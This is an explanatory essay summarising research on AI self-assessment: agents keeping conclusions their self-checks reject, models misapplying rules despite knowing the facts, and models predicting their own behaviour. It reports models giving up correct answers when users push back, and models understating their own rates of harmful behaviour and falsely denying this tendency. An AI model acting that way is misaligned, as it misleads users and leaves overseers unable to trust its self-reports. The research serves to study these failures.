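Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a system can become worse by dropping a conclusion it judges to be unjustified. Philosophers call someone epistemically akratic if they believe something while also believing that their evidence doesn't justify it. In Agolli's main example, an AI agent reasons correctly from a software library's source code that attackers could exploit one of the library's functions. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion.

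Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to keep or drop conclusions, and the information available to its self-assessment. These can differ. Agolli cites an experiment by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states scored 0.85 at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Asking the model whether its answers were true gave a score of 0.74.

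Suppose an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned against, and only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion whenever a certain internal signal is present. When it assesses itself, it can't use that signal but does have some other evidence.

| Does the agent keep the conclusion? | Does its self-assessment approve? | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
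|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 38 | 1 |
| yes | no | 57 | 44 |
| no | yes | 2 | 19 |
| no | no | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a rule that makes the agent drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects would change only the 101 cases in which the agent otherwise keeps a rejected conclusion, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one, it scores 95 − 45 = 50 without the rule and 38 − 1 = 37 with it. The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Among the conclusions the agent keeps without the rule, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are defective, compared with one of the 39 approved ones.

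In another of Agolli's examples, the self-assessment is right. An auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly challenges this conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. The agent that examined the software library has the same kind of conflict but needs the opposite correction. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree might therefore worsen whichever of the two was better.

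Agolli invented the numbers in the worked example and acknowledges that no study has yet shown that a real system has such a signal. The existing experiments measure whether answers are right, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. The evidence that self-checking helps is also mixed. Agolli cites earlier work in which models that reviewed their reasoning without outside help introduced more errors than they corrected, whereas Gemma made a net gain on trivia.

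### Reading the facts correctly and choosing wrongly

Sometimes a system has all the information it needs to avoid an error and makes the error anyway. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested GPT-6.1, which reasons before it acts, and 17 fast systems that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out their reasoning. In each of 19,663 situations, they asked the system for the next action and separately asked it factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

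The questions might have left out something that the decision required. Li and colleagues therefore constructed 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the action. Each situation came with an ordered list of rules, and the right action was the one given by the first rule whose condition held. The results for JEV, a commercial system, show where it went wrong:

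| How the action was chosen | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| JEV chose from the record of events | 79.1% |
| JEV chose from a list of the facts alone | 100% |
| JEV chose from the record plus its own earlier answers about the facts | 96.8% |
| Ordinary code applied the rules to JEV's answers | 99.6% |

JEV could identify the facts and could apply the rules, but often failed when it had to do both at once. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped the rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition also held. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that was irrelevant to the rules.

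These actions were wrong by the rules, regardless of what JEV could report about the situation. JEV had no plan to depart from, so they weren't slips. JEV chose correctly far more often when the researchers gave it back its own answers, which suggests that it had failed to combine the facts. This is evidence against a violation, which we might suspect if a person could state the rules and the facts but still broke the rules. The improvement didn't require a self-model either, because the answers described the situation and not JEV.

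The same remedy barely helped GPT-6.1, which scored 92.8% without it and 93.1% with it. GPT-6.1 had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of its 86 errors, and its own answers repeated the misreadings. The remedy also helped less in the original, more natural situations. It corrected about a third of the wrong actions JEV had taken after reading the facts correctly, but it also made some right actions wrong, and JEV's overall accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

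Some of the apparent errors in the first experiment were not errors, because the answer key was too strict. Li and colleagues discovered this by examining the three simulated environments, not the model: they searched ahead to find out what each action would lead to. When GPT-6.1 had read the facts correctly but chosen an action they had marked wrong, that action was just as good as the listed answer in 34%, 64% and 96% of cases, depending on the environment.

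### Predicting one's own behaviour

Language models readily describe how they would behave, so they can be wrong about themselves as well as about the world. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such descriptions with actual behaviour for 12 model configurations across nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and how this varies between academic subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject, which was false and didn't show where it was most likely to give in.

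The correlations below measure how well different predictions tracked the variation in a model's behaviour. A perfect prediction would score 1, and a useless one about 0.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
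| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect how AI systems usually behave, but little of how each model differs. The predictions were also biased in the models' favour. For behaviours that would be harmful at a high rate, the models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. A model that abandons a correct answer makes an error by the standard of the question, whether or not anyone asks it for a prediction. If it also denies ever doing this, it makes a second error, which it could not make without describing itself.

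Training can improve some self-predictions. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict properties of its next response, such as its second word. Its accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved (the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19).

Researchers disagree about what such training shows. Some have found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than other models trained to predict it, and infer that it has privileged access to itself. Others reply that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and that every model resembles itself most. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but denies that these results show they are aware of their own processing.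 Lindsey tested awareness more directly by planting representations of known concepts inside models and asking them about their internal states. According to Agolli, this succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own tendencies, Llama's behaviour shifted about five times as much as Gemma's. Llama's new descriptions therefore partly described the model as it was before training.

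If training a model to report its error rate also changes that rate, an accurate report must match the rate after training. Suppose a model gives in to 40% of users who wrongly disagree with it, and training it to report a rate of p changes its actual rate to 0.1 + 0.5p. If the developers train it to report 40%, its actual rate falls to 30%, so the report is wrong. If they then train it to report 30%, the rate falls to 25%. The report is accurate only when p = 0.1 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.2. The model then describes itself correctly but still gives in to 20% of users who wrongly disagree with it.
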